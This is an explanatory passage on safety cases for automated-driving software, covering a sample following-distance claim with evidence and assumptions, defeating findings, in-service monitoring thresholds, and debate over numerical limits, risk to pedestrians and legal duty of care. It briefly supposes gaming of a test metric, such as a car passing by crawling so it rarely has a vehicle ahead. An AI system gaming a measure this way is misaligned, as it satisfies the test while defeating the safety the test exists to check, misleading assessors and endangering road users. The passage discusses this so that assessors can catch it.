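| Claim | On the motorways in its ODD, software version 7 breaks the safe-distance rule on fewer than 1% of 100-second journeys |
| Argument | A car that obeys the rule can stop behind a vehicle that brakes suddenly. The test journeys are typical of the ODD. Version 7 passed the test, and production cars run version 7 |
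| Evidence | 598 simulated journeys without a breach, in scenarios the developer had not seen; braking tests on a track; a comparison of gaps in simulation and on the road; matching digital fingerprints for the tested and installed files |
| Assumptions | The car can always brake at 4 m/s² or more; vehicles ahead brake at no more than 8 m/s²; perception errors stay within the range simulated in the test; the breach rate on the road is at most 0.5 percentage points above the simulated rate |

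The 598 journeys show with 95% confidence that the simulated breach rate is below 0.5%. The other half of the permitted 1% allows for the difference between the simulator and the road. The assumption that the breach rates differ by no more than 0.5 percentage points is the weakest part of the case, because a few hundred road journeys can't confirm such close agreement.

A useful safety case also lists findings that would defeat the claim:

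- A production car manages only 3 m/s² on a wet road inside the ODD, so the safe distance in the rule is too short.
- The developer used some of the test scenarios to choose between checkpoints.
- Real drivers often brake as they cut in, and simulated drivers never do.
- The car passed by driving so slowly that it rarely had a vehicle ahead.
- Cars in service break the rule on clearly more than 1% of journeys.

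A list like this gives the assessor something to look for and makes it harder for the developer to explain away a bad result later. AMLAS similarly requires monitoring in service to check that the main assumptions still hold. Its reinforcement-learning version also includes recording the sequences of actions before a failure, since a single bad action may not explain it.

### The dispute over numerical limits

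Supporters of numerical limits point out that two manufacturers who run the same test can compare their results. Numerical results also make it possible to spot deterioration before the limit is exceeded. If one software version breaks the rule on 0.2% of journeys and the next on 0.8%, both meet a limit of 1%, but the increase is a good reason to find out what changed. And a developer who has agreed to a threshold has less room to argue that a poor result is acceptable.

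Someone still has to use judgment to choose the numbers, including the braking strengths assumed in calculating the RSS distance. But a published assumption is easier to challenge than an assessor's general impression that a car drives safely.

Critics reply that developers will optimise for the measure and neglect the safety it is meant to represent. The usual defence is to set several limits that are hard to meet together by cheating. For example, a car that crawls to avoid following too closely fails a limit on completed journeys, and one that brakes hard to restore its gap fails a limit on harsh braking. But each extra limit gives a good car another chance to fail by bad luck. A car with a 95% chance of passing each of ten independent tests passes all ten only about 60% of the time, so larger sets of limits need longer tests.

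An average can also hide who bears the risk. Suppose human drivers in a city kill ten car occupants and two pedestrians, and an automated fleet kills four of each over the same distance. Total deaths have fallen by a third, but pedestrian deaths have doubled. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer and one of the main authors of UL 4600, has long argued that a better average does not justify shifting risk onto vulnerable road users. Separate limits for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists would reveal this shift if the developer records enough encounters with each group.

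Limits also don't cover hazards that nobody listed. A car can keep the required following distance and still drive into a ladder lying in the road. Indicators from cars in service help, especially broad ones such as hard braking or unexplained stops, because they can reveal a problem before anyone has identified its cause. In the approach Koopman favours, each indicator has a threshold and belongs to a claim in the safety case, so crossing the threshold is evidence that the claim is false.

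For the car-following claim, the manufacturer could check 10,000 independent journeys a week and investigate if more than 124 contain a breach. If the true rate were exactly 1%, this threshold would cause a false alarm in less than one week in a hundred. If the rate doubled to 2%, an average of 200 journeys a week would contain a breach, and the count would almost certainly exceed 124 in the first week.

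The legal objection is harder to answer with more numbers, because courts judge negligence case by case. A driver who runs a red light and hits someone has been negligent, even after thirty years of careful driving. Koopman and the lawyer William Widen argue that an automated driver should owe other people the same duty of care. On that view, a breach rate below 1% is no defence for a crash that a careful driver would have avoided.

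Supporters can answer that approval and liability are different decisions. An authority has to decide about a whole type of vehicle before most of its journeys have happened, so it needs evidence about rates, whereas a court decides about one journey afterwards. An assessor can also investigate each serious breach, even when the total is under the limit, and can treat meeting the limit as necessary but not sufficient for approval.
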